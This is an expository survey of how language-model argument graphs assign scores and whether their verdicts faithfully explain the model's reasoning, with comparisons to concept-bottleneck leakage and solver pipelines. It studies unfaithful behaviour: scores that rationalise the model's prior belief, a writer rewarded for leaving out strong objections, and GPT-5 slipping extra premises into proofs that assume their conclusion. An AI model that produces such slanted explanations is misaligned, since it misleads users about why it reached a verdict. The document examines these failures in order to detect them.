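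All of the benefit from the arguments came from the other 900 or so claims, where the Decider was less sure and there was a net gain of about 39 correct answers. The formula makes this pattern likely, because a root score near 0.5 needs little net attack or support to cross that threshold. The pattern is also consistent with a sensible design in which arguments settle the doubtful cases and leave the clear ones alone. But users then learn least from the graph's arguments about the verdicts on which the system is most confident.

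In one debate, the arguments reversed the verdict that the model's own score would have given. The motion was that sports should accept performance-enhancing drugs, and the claim was that the side in favour would win over more of the audience. Perplexity Decider gave the claim a score of 0.385. Under the mirrored flip condition, the arguments needed a net support of about 0.19 to make the verdict True. Their net support was about 0.23, which raised the score to 0.526 and made the verdict True, which was correct.

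Two rebuttals in the second layer were decisive. They argued that the opposing speakers' emotional anecdotes would reinforce the views of people who already agreed with them but not persuade the undecided. When Han and colleagues cancelled the rebuttals' effect, the claim ended at 0.492 and the verdict was False. With a neutral root, the claim would have ended at about 0.61 with the rebuttals and 0.59 without them, so the verdict would have been True either way. The rebuttals decided the outcome only because the Decider had started the claim at 0.385. An explanation that listed the two rebuttals but not the root score would omit the reason they mattered.

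In ARGORA, three language model "experts" each propose an answer to a question and argue for and against the proposals, and a coordinating model scores every argument. Each proposal becomes the root of its own graph, and the strongest root wins. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARGORA*, compared the highest-scoring proposal before the formula ran with the winner afterwards. They subtracted the number of right answers that became wrong from the number of wrong answers that became right, and divided by the number of questions on which the experts' answers differed. When all the experts agree, every root gives the same answer, so the formula can't reverse it. With GPT-4o mini and DF-QuAD, the result was positive on six of seven benchmarks, meaning the arguments corrected more errors than they caused.

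ARGORA can also remove any argument's link and recompute the winner, which shows whether the decision depended on that argument. Jin and colleagues also use link removal to let the model's own judgment change the graph's answer. The coordinating model judges the discussion without seeing the graph or its scores. If it chooses a different answer with enough confidence, the software looks for a single link whose removal would make the graph produce that answer. If removing the link brings the graph close enough to the model's judgment without changing the other strengths too much, the software removes it and adopts the new answer.

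The edited graph computes the final answer exactly, so it is as faithful by construction as any other argument graph. But ARGORA removed the link because doing so led to the answer that the model's own score already favored. This is a limited version of the rationalizer, except that ARGORA records the override in its report, where a reader can see it. In the experiments with DF-QuAD, the override changed accuracy on only three of the seven benchmarks, and by no more than half a point.

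## Experiments on how the arguments' scores are set

When the root score is neutral, the verdict depends on the links and scores of the arguments below the claim. Developers have set these scores by asking the language model for each one, averaging its ratings on several criteria, training a model to give scores that lead to correct verdicts, or giving every argument the same score.

### Asking the model for a number

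The ArgLLM scoring prompt has the model rate how compelling the argument is, but it also defines 0% as definitely invalid and 100% as definitely valid, and describes the answer as a predicted likelihood that the argument is valid. A reader who sees 85% next to "Kepler's works were once controversial" can't tell whether the model rated the sentence's likelihood of being true or its strength as a reason to think that Spain banned Kepler's works.

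If an argument's score is the likelihood that it is valid, people could check the scores by testing whether about 85% of the arguments scored at 85% are valid. This would require human judges, but the ArgLLM developers evaluated the scores only by the resulting verdicts.

Zhou and colleagues used the same yardstick to test whether more elaborate measures of confidence would do better than asking. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini on the three ArgLLM question sets, with two sizes of graph and both kinds of root score, which makes 36 settings of 500 claims each. The alternatives have the model write ten versions and measure how well they agree:

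- Semantic entropy sorts the versions into groups with the same meaning and measures how widely the model's probability spreads across the groups.
- Eccentricity places the versions in a space according to how strongly they imply one another and measures their average distance from the centre.
- LUQ takes every pair of versions and averages how far one implies the other instead of contradicting it.

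Asking the model directly was the most accurate method in 25 of the 36 settings, counting one tie with LUQ, and was never significantly worse than the best. Its advantage was clearest with a neutral root, where it came first in 16 of 18 settings and LUQ's average accuracy was 57.4%, 7 points lower. Semantic entropy could not run on GPT-4o mini because it needs a model's internal probabilities. On the other two models it averaged 54.3%, against 62.2% for asking. With an estimated root, asking came first in only 9 of 18 settings, which would be expected if the root score already determined many of the verdicts.

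Unlike the prompted scores, the numbers from the sampling methods measure how consistently the model writes the same thing, and a model can consistently write a bad argument. Their raw values also don't fit a scale from 0 to 1, so Zhou and colleagues sorted them into 20 equally sized groups and spread the groups over the scale. A score of 0.7 therefore means roughly that the model was more consistent on this argument than on 70% of the others. The same argument could get a different score in a different batch, and a reader would need the whole batch to reproduce a score.

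Zhou and colleagues also treated the claim's final strength as a probability and calculated its Brier score, the average squared gap between the strength and the right answer (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better. Asking had the best Brier score in 18 of the 36 settings, more than any other method. But in 11 settings it scored worse than 0.25, which a reader would get by ignoring the strengths and giving every claim a 50% chance of being true. Its score reached 0.353 for Gemma 2 on medical claims.

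### Why accurate verdicts don't validate the scores

Zhou and colleagues recommend ArgLLMs as a test bed for confidence measures because the test needs only the right answer to each claim, not labels for the arguments. They assume that arguments for a wrong answer will generally be less convincing, which seems reasonable on average but can fail. The TruthfulClaim set consists largely of common misconceptions, and some misconceptions are common because the argument for them sounds good. A scorer that correctly rated those arguments as convincing would produce wrong verdicts.

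Conversely, a scorer could be accurate without using the arguments, because the rationalizer's verdicts are exactly as accurate as the beliefs it starts from. Zhou and colleagues' results show that prompted scores produce correct verdicts more often than the alternatives do, but not whether those scores measure the arguments.

They also warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose a scoring method that favours an agenda and present the resulting graphs as evidence. They recommend that anyone who shows ArgLLM outputs disclose the scoring method. Disclosure helps only if readers can rerun the method, and even an honest rerun gives somewhat different numbers.

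The prompt for writing arguments also matters, because it determines when the model may leave one out. Zhou and colleagues found a flaw in the original prompt and corrected it before running their tests. The original wording called for an argument, even an attacking one, only if there was a non-zero probability that the claim was true. A model that gave a claim zero probability could therefore return "N/A" instead of a strong attack, leaving the supporting argument unopposed.

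### Averaging three criteria

In ARGORA, the system in which several model "experts" debate, the coordinating model rates each argument on its relevance to the task, the evidence it offers and its logical soundness, and the software averages the three ratings. Jin and colleagues chose these criteria after reading the experts' output, where some arguments named an answer without a reason and others discussed the question without settling on an answer. They write that human ratings would be preferable but impractical at this scale.

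A reader can check criteria more easily than a single number. Two people are more likely to agree on whether an argument offers any evidence than on the broader question of whether it is compelling. But none of the three criteria, as Jin and colleagues define them, measures whether the argument is true. An argument with an invented statistic could be relevant, appear well supported and contain no contradiction.

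Averaging also lets two good ratings outweigh a fatal one. An argument rated 0.05 for relevance and 0.95 for both evidence and soundness scores 0.65, whereas multiplying the ratings would give about 0.05. The relevance rating also measures relevance to the question under debate, not to the argument being attacked or supported, so a rebuttal can score well even if it misses the point it is meant to answer.

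Jin and colleagues found that language models tend to give scores of exactly 0 or 1, and that their other scores are too generous, often 0.8 or above regardless of the argument's quality. ARGORA excludes 0 and 1. It also tells the model to give 0.5 to an argument that adequately meets a criterion, and to expect most scores to fall between 0.30 and 0.70.

The formula shows why. Suppose a claim has three supporters and three attackers, and each supporter scores 0.1 higher than each attacker.

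| Supporters | Attackers | Pooled support | Pooled attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 each | 0.4 each | 0.875 | 0.784 | 0.091 |
| 0.9 each | 0.8 each | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.007 |

When scores are high, both pools are close to 1, so the difference between the two sides almost disappears. Near-duplicate arguments also push the pools toward 1, so ARGORA also compares the wording of new arguments with those already in the graph and drops the ones that are too similar.

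The prompt partly determines what the scores mean. ARGORA's prompt defines 0.5 as the score for an adequate argument, so a 0.6 in ARGORA and a 0.6 in an ArgLLM are not the same judgement.

With GPT-4o mini, ARGORA scored 88.2% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into false answers, compared with 82.6% for the best baseline without a graph. On the other six benchmarks, ARGORA ranged from 1 point worse than the best such baseline to 3 points better. These comparisons test the debate, the scores and the formula together, so they don't show how much the criteria contributed.

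Jin and colleagues also measured how far the final strength of the strongest correct answer was above that of the strongest wrong one. The average gap was 0.27 on TruthfulQA and 0.19 on a set of medical exam questions. On the other five question sets it was between −0.05 and 0.05, so a reader would learn very little about which answer was right by comparing their final strengths.

### Whether the guarantee survives ARGORA's override

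ARGORA's override, which removes a link so that the graph produces the answer the coordinating model favours, follows fixed conditions. The software first converts the final strengths of the competing answers into shares that add up to 1, and does the same with the model's own confidence in each answer. It considers a removal only if the model's share for its favourite exceeds the graph's share for the current winner by at least a set margin. Among the removals that would make the model's favourite win, it looks for the one with the lowest value of:

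distance between the two sets of shares + λ × average change in the graph's strengths

The weight λ sets how heavily changes to the graph count against a removal. The software leaves the graph unchanged if that gives a lower value.

Anyone can still recompute the final answer from the edited graph, but contestability is less secure. Suppose a user raises the score of an argument for answer A, so that A now leads B by 0.52 to 0.48. If the model's own share for B is 0.70 and the software runs the override again, it may remove a link that helped A and return B, so the user's correction would not change the answer. The properties that Freedman and colleagues proved don't rule this out, because the proofs cover only cases where nothing else in the graph changes after the user's edit.

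The removed argument also keeps its score. It might have a score of 0.6 but no influence on the result, so a reader has to check the record of removed links as well as the scores.

### Training the scorer

Inference-time argumentation, the system trained by Freedman and colleagues, uses the formula both during and after training. One model writes the arguments, all directly below the claim. Another reads the claim, one argument and the label "support" or "attack", and returns a score. Both models start as Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The claim's own score stays at 0.5.

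Training the scorer takes two phases. In the first, a small added component learns to reproduce the scores that the untrained model gives when asked. In the second, the scorer rates the arguments for a claim whose verdict is known, DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength, and the software measures the error:

error = (computed strength − target)²

The target is 1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one and 0.5 for an uncertain one. Since DF-QuAD is differentiable, the software can calculate how a small change in each score would change the error, and it adjusts the scorer accordingly.

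If a true claim has one supporter scored 0.7 and one attacker scored 0.6, its strength is 0.55 and the error is about 0.20. Raising the supporter's score reduces the error at a rate of 0.45, and so does lowering the attacker's. Training therefore raises the supporter's score and lowers the attacker's by equal amounts. It would do the same if the supporter were nonsense and the attacker a serious objection, because the error depends only on the scores, the side each argument is on and the correct verdict.

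A scorer could reduce this error by learning what makes an argument good, if good arguments are more common on the correct side. It could also reduce it by learning which claims are true and scoring the two sides to match. This second method would be leakage, and it is possible because the scorer's prompt contains the claim.

Freedman and colleagues added two further penalties based on the arguments' scores. The consistency penalty grows when the scorer gives different scores to paraphrases of the same argument. The ranking penalty uses four arguments of decreasing quality that GPT-5 wrote for the same side of a claim, and it applies unless each better argument scores at least 0.1 higher than each worse one.

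The system was tested on two sets of claims that can be true, false or uncertain. One is a balanced mixture of 750 claims from existing datasets. The other is AVeriTeC, which has 1,746 claims from real fact-checks. The figure reported for AVeriTeC is the average of the accuracies on the three verdicts. Guessing would give about 33% on both.

| System | Mixed claims | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 63.5% | 45.4% |
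| Direct answer, trained on labelled claims | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| Direct answer, trained by reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Graph, every argument scored 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% |
| Graph, scores from asking the model | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Graph, scorer trained on verdicts only | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Graph, scorer trained on verdicts, consistency and ranking | 58.4% | 46.6% |

Both trained scorers in the table learned from arguments that GPT-5 wrote. On the mixed claims, the scorer trained on verdicts alone did better than every system without a graph, though its lead over the best of them is within the margin of error. It clearly beat asking the model for scores. The gain depended on which model wrote the training arguments, since verdict training gave only 58.8% on the mixed claims when the scorer learned from Qwen's own. Freedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small Gemma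 model, and the best trained scorer came within a point of direct answers on the mixed claims but stayed 4 points behind on AVeriTeC.

In the row where every argument scores 0.5, the formula's answer depends only on the number of arguments for and against the claim, not on their quality. It returns True only if the claim has at least one supporter and no attackers, or one attacker and at least three supporters. It returns False when these counts are reversed, and Uncertain otherwise. On the mixed claims, this version still came within 3 points of the one that uses the model's own scores, and it matched that version on AVeriTeC. Much of that system's accuracy must therefore come from how many arguments the model wrote on each side.

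### Argument strength or the truth of the claim

Freedman and colleagues measured how well each scorer ranked sets of four arguments in their intended order, where 1 is perfect agreement. The untrained model scored 0.878. Training on verdicts alone lowered agreement to 0.709 for the scorer that learned from GPT-5's arguments and to 0.525 for the one that learned from Qwen's. Adding the other penalties raised it to 0.921 and 0.944, respectively.

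The scorer with the best verdicts on the mixed claims had become worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones, which suggests that some of what it learned was about the claims. The scorer that ranked arguments better was 9 points less accurate on the same set. Freedman and colleagues suggest that noise in the artificial training data may explain part of the drop in ranking ability. Accurate verdicts and good ranking also don't always conflict. When they retrained both scorers with quadratic energy instead of DF-QuAD, both reached about 68% accuracy on the mixed claims.

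The intended order is itself a judgement by language models. GPT-5 wrote the arguments from strongest to weakest, and a set counted only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced that order. Freedman and colleagues leave comparison with human judgements to future work.

The ranking test has a more serious gap, because it compares arguments only within one side of one claim. Suppose a scorer added 0.2 to every argument supporting a claim it treated as true. The order would stay the same, so the scorer would pass. The consistency test has the same gap, since paraphrases of one argument would get the same bonus.

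The mixed claims also give the scorer a shortcut. The true and false claims come from one dataset and the uncertain ones from another, made up of debate topics. A scorer could learn that claims that sound like debate topics should end near 0.5, regardless of the arguments. The systems without a graph could use the same shortcut, so it doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the result is weaker evidence about arguments. On AVeriTeC, where all the claims come from fact-checks, the scorer that did best on the mixed claims was only 0.6 points ahead of the untrained direct answer.

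A simple test would separate argument strength from belief in the claim. Researchers would replace every argument with an irrelevant sentence, such as "Bananas grow in warm countries", and score it once as a supporter and once as an attacker. Both scores should be close to 0. If the sentence got 0.6 as a supporter and 0.3 as an attacker, the gap could only come from the scorer's view of the claim. Researchers would then run the formula on these meaningless graphs to measure the overall effect. Any accuracy above 33% would come from something other than the arguments.

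In the second test, human raters would pick out pairs of equally strong arguments, one supporting a true claim and the other a false one. A scorer that measures strength should score the two alike on average.

The consistency results give some idea of how precise the scores are. Under plain prompting, the variance in scores between paraphrases was 0.013, a standard deviation of about 0.11. Rewording an argument could therefore easily close or reverse the gap between a supporter scored 0.7 and an attacker scored 0.6. Training reduced the standard deviation to between 0.07 and 0.09.

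### Training the writer

Freedman and colleagues also trained the model that writes the arguments, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and training favours those with higher rewards. A set of arguments scores 100 points if the claim's strength is in the range for the correct verdict, and fewer the further the strength is from that range. For a true claim, a strength of 0.55 scores 65 points and a strength of 0.2 scores −40. Output that the software can't read as arguments scores −1,000.

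This reward gives the writer an incentive to offer a weak objection to a true claim, or none. If it writes a supporting argument scored 0.7 and an objection scored only 0.2, the claim reaches 0.75 and the verdict is True. Checking the scores would not reveal the problem, because a reader could agree with both and still be misled if the graph lacks a better objection.

Training the writer changed accuracy little. When the scores came from asking the model, accuracy rose by 0.6 points on the mixed claims and 2 points on AVeriTeC. Combining the trained writer with the best trained scorer slightly lowered accuracy on both. Freedman and colleagues have not yet compared the arguments from before and after training, a comparison that would show whether the objections became weaker.

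### Giving every argument the same score

A developer can also remove the model's scores. *ArgRAG*, by Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, builds the graph from documents retrieved for the claim. Each passage becomes an argument with a base score of 0.5. A language model labels how each passage bears on the claim and on the other passages, and the quadratic energy semantics computes the verdict.

Here every passage starts at 0.5, so the starting score reflects no judgement that a user could dispute. The judgements are in which passages the search returns and how the model labels the links. If the claim also starts at 0.5 and no passage bears on another, the verdict is True exactly when more passages support the claim than attack it. Three supporting passages and two attacking ones give the claim a strength of 0.6, even if the three come from websites that copied the same press release and the two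 are independent studies.

Equal starting scores also can't settle a conflict between two passages. If the passages attack each other and no other argument affects them, both scores fall to about 0.42, even if one passage is more reliable.

A reader can check a link label better than a score, because the passage exists outside the model and can be compared with the claim. Long passages make this harder. *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026) criticizes ArgRAG for treating each retrieved passage as a single argument. A passage that reports a finding and then a failed attempt to repeat it would need two opposite labels.

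Zhu and colleagues report strong accuracy for ArgRAG on two fact-checking benchmarks, PubHealth and RAGuard. Han and colleagues got less favourable results when they ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on three other question sets. They compared ArgRAG with asking the model to answer from the same passages, and also tried versions in which the model estimates the scores. The table shows accuracy with ten retrieved passages.

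| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers from the passages | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| ArgRAG, every passage at 0.5 | 68.7% | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| ArgRAG with estimated scores | 69.0% | 65.8% | 80.5% |
| ArgRAG with estimated scores and link weights | 69.2% | 68.8% | 81.0% |

Estimated scores helped on all three sets, but by less than a point on CONFACT, which is built around conflicting sources. Even with link weights, the graph stayed 2 to 9 points behind the model's direct reading of the same passages. The scores alone therefore can't explain why ArgRAG did worse, and the remaining gap must come from the labels, the formula or the reduction of a whole passage to one argument. The AVeriTeC figures are not comparable with those for inference-time argumentation, because Han and colleagues asked only for True or False.

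Qlt-Arg, Han and colleagues' own system for retrieved evidence, uses scores in a more limited way. When two passages contradict each other, a model rates the credibility of both, and the more credible one attacks the other. Only the order of the two ratings affects the graph. In one example, the question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A news report's headline described a burn, but its body said that vomiting had torn the oesophagus. The model rated the body at 0.62 and the headline at 0.40, so the body attacked the headline.

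A reader can judge whether an article's body is more reliable than its headline without deciding whether 0.62 is the right number. But a difference of 0.01 would decide the direction of the attack just as a larger one would. In most cases, the credibility ratings also didn't affect which passages the graph accepted, because with ten passages it accepted all of them in 73% of the CONFACT questions and 93.5% of the DeepFact-Bench questions.

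## Evidence from other systems that translate first and compute second

No published experiment appears to have separated the part of a base score that reflects the argument from the part that reflects the model's opinion of the claim. Researchers have studied the same problem more closely in two other kinds of system that translate first and compute second. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network describes an input in terms of named features, and a simpler classifier computes the answer from that description. In a solver pipeline, a language model translates a problem into formal logic, and a program called a solver works out what follows. In both, a person can read what the first step passes to the second.

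### A model that knows only 3s and 4s

A concept bottleneck model for identifying birds might first estimate whether the bird in a photograph has red plumage or a pointed beak, and then predict the species from those estimates. A user who sees that the beak estimate is wrong can correct it and get a new prediction, much as an ArgLLM user can change a base score. The estimates can be "soft", such as a 0.8 probability of a pointed beak, or "hard", meaning rounded to yes or no.

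*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on leakage that Anita Mahinpei and others published in 2021. The model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, a task called ParityMNIST, and had only two concepts, "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". The researchers removed every 3 and 4 from the data, so both concepts were false for every remaining picture. A model that used only this information would be right about half the time, but this one was right about 69% of the time. When Lockhart and colleagues ran the task, accuracy was 67.3% with soft concepts and 50.5% with hard ones.

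The extra accuracy came from small differences in the probabilities. A network that looks for 3s might give a picture of a 9 a 2% chance of being a 3 and a picture of a 6 a 1% chance. The difference means little for recognizing 3s, but a classifier trained on thousands of such probabilities can learn which values tend to go with odd digits. A user would see "almost certainly not a 3, almost certainly not a 4" next to the answer "odd", which gives them no reason for the answer even though it was computed from those two probabilities.

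Rounding the concepts fixes this case but can lower accuracy, because uncertainty about a concept can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which a concept's ambiguity indicated the answer, and rounding cut accuracy on it from 99.7% to 51.9%. To recover the lost accuracy, they switched off random parts of the network, rounded its prediction, repeated this many times and averaged the results. Accuracy on the ambiguous data rose to 95.2%, while accuracy on the digits stayed at chance. A developer of argument graphs could try something similar by asking the model many times whether an argument is valid, yes or no, and using the share of yeses as the base score. That would remove meaningless differences in the decimals but not bias, because a model that favours the claim would presumably answer yes more often for arguments that support it.

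### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, proposed a formula for the amount of leakage. Write y for the correct answer, c for the true concepts and ĉ for the model's estimates of them:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(y | c) is the uncertainty left about the answer y once you know the true concepts c, and H(y | ĉ, c) is the uncertainty left once you also see the model's estimates ĉ. If the estimates contain no information beyond the concepts, seeing them doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and the leakage is 0.

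In the digits task, the true concepts are the same for every picture, so H(y | c) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. To allow 67.3% accuracy, the soft estimates must remove at least 0.09 bits of that uncertainty. A leak of less than a tenth of the possible maximum can therefore be enough to raise accuracy by 17 points.

Nobody knows these entropies for realistic data, so Makonnen and colleagues estimate them by training two classifiers to predict y, one from c alone and one from both c and ĉ, and comparing how well they do. On artificial data where they could set the amount of leakage, the estimates generally rose and fell with the true amount, but some were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity. The results also depended on the type of classifier, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was the most reliable. These results support using the measure to compare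 versions of a system more than they support relying on any single value.

The formula can't be applied directly to most argument graphs because c, the true strength of each argument, is missing. Anyone can look at a bird's beak, but there is no agreed true strength for "Kepler's works were once controversial". The formula becomes usable if every argument in the graph is an irrelevant sentence, as in the banana test suggested for trained scorers. The true strength of each argument is then 0 in every graph, so c gives no information about y and the leakage is H(y) − H(y | scores). This would be the argument-graph version of the ParityMNIST experiment, and researchers could estimate the leakage from claims with known answers, without human ratings of any argument.

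Two features of most argument-graph systems should limit their leakage. First, DF-QuAD is fixed, unlike Mahinpei's second classifier, which learned to decode the odd patterns in the concept probabilities. Information can affect DF-QuAD's verdict only by raising the scores on one side. Second, most systems prompt the model for base scores instead of training it to produce them, so no training process rewards it for hiding the answer there. The exception is the trained scorer of Freedman and colleagues, which learns from errors in the verdict.

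Neither feature rules out leakage. In the digits experiment, the network that produced the concepts was trained only to recognise them, but its output still carried information about parity. A language model that is given the claim while it scores can leak information much more directly, and DF-QuAD carries any bias in those scores towards one side into its result.

### Leakage that somebody might want

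Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that the usual campaign against leakage is a mistake. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a model has to identify reptiles and nobody included "has scales" among the concepts, a model without leakage must do badly, because the information it needs cannot get through. He therefore distinguishes "benign" leakage, which meets two conditions:

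- Sufficiency: the leaked part contains what the answer requires and the concepts lack.
- Localization: the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a user changes when correcting that concept.

One experiment compared two models on photographs of birds, with only 22 concepts. The first model could use only these concepts. The second also had 500 numbers with no assigned meaning, and its training penalised wrong answers given when all the concepts were set to their true values.

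| | No leakage | 500 extra numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the bird species | 47.61% | 73.31% |
| Accuracy on the concepts (AUC) | 93.90% | 93.65% |

The model with extra numbers also responded well to corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs that each of the two models weighted most, and an average of 4.3 matched. Two models without leakage that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45. Without the special training, the overlap fell to about 2, and some leaky models hardly improved when users corrected their concepts.

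This is good evidence that corrections can work despite leakage, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain the answer. A list of the five largest weights does not show how much the 500 other numbers contribute together, and presumably most of the extra 26 points of accuracy came from them. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial and argues that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than one from an inaccurate model. He does not try to answer the worry that leaked information could include shortcuts that make a model unfair, which an auditor would care about most.

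In an argument graph, the estimated root score is the closest equivalent to his extra numbers. It has its own place in the graph and can include any information the model has that the arguments omit. A leaning within the arguments' own scores fails the localization condition, because the user sees one number for each argument and can't separate the leaning from the rest. Estimating the root doesn't remove the leaning from those scores. On this view, an estimated root could be defensible, as long as developers describe the arguments as a partial explanation.

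### The right verdict from the wrong translation

Solver pipelines resemble argument graphs more closely, because a language model does the translation, usually without being trained for it. The solver is often Z3, which checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Its answers are as reliable as DF-QuAD's arithmetic, but both apply only to what the language model passed on.

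Suppose a problem requires a parcel to weigh more than 5 kg and the model writes "less than 5 kg". Each condition can be met by some weight, so the solver Z3 returns "satisfiable" for both, and comparing verdicts would not reveal the mistake. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) calls this verdict-preserving unfaithfulness. Its method for detecting the problem is to use the solver to look for a case in which one translation holds and the other fails, such as a parcel of 6 kg, and to check in both directions. If there is no such case, the translations are equivalent.

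They applied the check to 950 translations of 197 problems, all written by language models and none deliberately damaged. In 260 of them, or 27%, the translation gave the same verdict as the reference translation but was not equivalent to it. Singh and colleagues assembled this set to test detectors, so 27% does not estimate how often the fault occurs in ordinary use.

They also proved that comparing verdicts can never find these errors. When a correct translation is paired with a faulty one that has the same verdict, any score that depends only on the verdict is the same for both, so using it to choose the correct one is no better than chance.

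That proof applies unchanged to argument graphs. If a fair graph and a rationalizer's graph both end in True, checking the verdicts won't distinguish them.

A detector that uses more than the verdict can do much better. Singh and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter language model to read a problem and its translation and estimate whether the translation was correct. Given one correct and one faulty translation, it rated the correct one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 86% for a method that relies on the most common result among five translations. But its training labels came from Z3 and the reference translations. On a set of disputed cases, it scored 0.907 on the same measure when predicting equivalence to the reference, but only 0.679 when predicting how a panel of language models interpreted the problem. Nobody could produce equivalent training labels for base scores,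 because there are no reference scores and no solver to compare them.

### Valid proofs from unfaithful premises

Kim and colleagues studied a setting that also has no reference. Their models translated 303 logic problems into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs, and invented the vocabulary for each problem. In the two-stage version, a model first wrote the premises and the statement to be proved, then had to prove the statement without changing either.

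GPT-5 added its own premises during the proof in 107 of 909 runs. Two of those runs were on faulty problems, and in 59 of the other 105, it assumed the conclusion. Software can catch added premises by comparing the premises before and after the proof.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the premises at that stage, but some of its translations were wrong from the start. One problem had the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The proof was valid, the answer (True) was correct, and the language model that Kim and colleagues used to look for unfaithful translations did not detect the error.

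An argument-graph system could fail through a later change to the graph or through the model slanting the graph while writing it. If the software stores the graph as first written, a later change, such as ARGORA's removal of a link, is easy to find. Slanting would leave no such trace because the graph would be consistent from beginning to end.

Most cases did not fail this way. When the models wrote the premises and the proof together, 94% to 98% of their True or False answers were correct in the standard condition. The judge also rated the translation as faithful for 95 of the 124 wrong answers across all the one-pass conditions. That share is too high if the judge missed some unfaithful translations.

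### Contracts

Legal text is harder to translate. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) gave five models clauses from real non-disclosure agreements and asked whether each clause entailed a statement, contradicted it or did neither. They compared the model's direct answer, its answer after translating the clause and the statement into logic, and Z3's answer from that translation.

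| Model | Direct answer | Model's answer from the translation | Z3's answer from the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always answering "neither" would have been right 48% of the time. Z3 makes no logical mistakes, so the errors come from the translations, which Wang and colleagues call "the primary bottleneck". Some translations left out an assumption that the clause needed, while others added assumptions that it didn't contain. For a clause about returning materials on request, a model added rules about permissions and about obligations that outlast the contract.

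Part of the gap does not carry over to argument graphs, because an ArgLLM only has to write sentences and percentages, not runnable code. Wang and colleagues counted a translation as an error if its code still wouldn't run after three attempts at repair, which happened with 28.7% of Llama's translations and 23.6% of DeepSeek's. Claude's code always ran in the end, and using the solver was 11 points more accurate than having Claude answer directly, so better translators may remove much of the bottleneck.

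The study also supports computing the answer outside the model. Wang and colleagues asked the models to classify each statement as if they were running the solver on their own translation. The models often reported that the clause entailed or contradicted the statement when the solver actually returned "neither". The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% excluding translations that failed to run). All five models' answers were more accurate than the solver's, but a user who took them for the result of a formal calculation would have been misled. Argument-graph systems that apply the formula in software avoid this problem.

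Disagreement among people may matter more for base scores. Two annotators labelled the contract examples using written guidelines and a strict definition of entailment, and they agreed on 81%. They mostly disagreed about whether a clause gave a statement enough support. An ArgLLM's scoring prompt contains a similar question without the strict definition, and the answer has to be a percentage.

### What software can check in a graph

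Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, sort the properties of a generated graph by what can check them. A short program can decide structural questions exactly, such as whether every link joins two existing arguments, whether the graph contains a loop, or whether a quoted statement occurs in the source text. A solver can decide whether the graph can be evaluated and whether its main claim survives the attacks on it. Only a person or a language model can judge whether a link makes sense and whether the graph matches the text.

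One study tested how well a language model checks the structure of argument graphs. It started with 112 short texts whose graphs human annotators had drawn, damaged copies of the graphs in four ways, and had Gemini 3.7 Flash review each copy three times. The model detected between 96% and 100% of each type of damage. However, it also flagged 11 of the 112 undamaged graphs as faulty, and for 6.2% of the undamaged graphs it gave different results for identical requests. A program makes neither kind of error and takes about a millisecond, while the model took nearly three seconds. The graphs had at most ten nodes, and a language model might miss more damage in larger ones.

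Exact checks cover only what somebody has specified. Bąba and Chudziak also had the model fill in graphs using fixed lists of allowed values for some fields, and it never used a value outside them. For the type of reasoning in each argument, they gave an informal instruction instead of a list, and 24 of the 112 graphs contained a label that wasn't a type of reasoning. The program accepted these labels because it had no list to check them against.

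In an ArgLLM, the software assembles the tree, so there are few structural errors to find. A program could confirm that every score lies between 0 and 1, but it would pass an argument that deserves 0.3 and got 0.85. Bąba and Chudziak point out that in ArgLLMs the base scores and the labels for attack and support "are never checked". The solver check is also less useful for ArgLLMs than for essays. If an essay argues for a conclusion and the conclusion loses in the graph, the translation is probably wrong. An ArgLLM starts from a claim that may be true or false, so neither a win nor a loss suggests an error.

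### Graphs drawn from a text and graphs drawn from memory

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts an argument graph from a text. A language model lists the statements that belong to the argument and picks out the conclusion. It then finds the statements that support or attack the conclusion, then those that bear on each of these, and so on. The software considers only statements that it has not yet placed, so no loop can form. Pirozelli and colleagues report that the system recovers the structure of textbook arguments adequately, which they checked by hand, and performs reasonably on existing annotated datasets.

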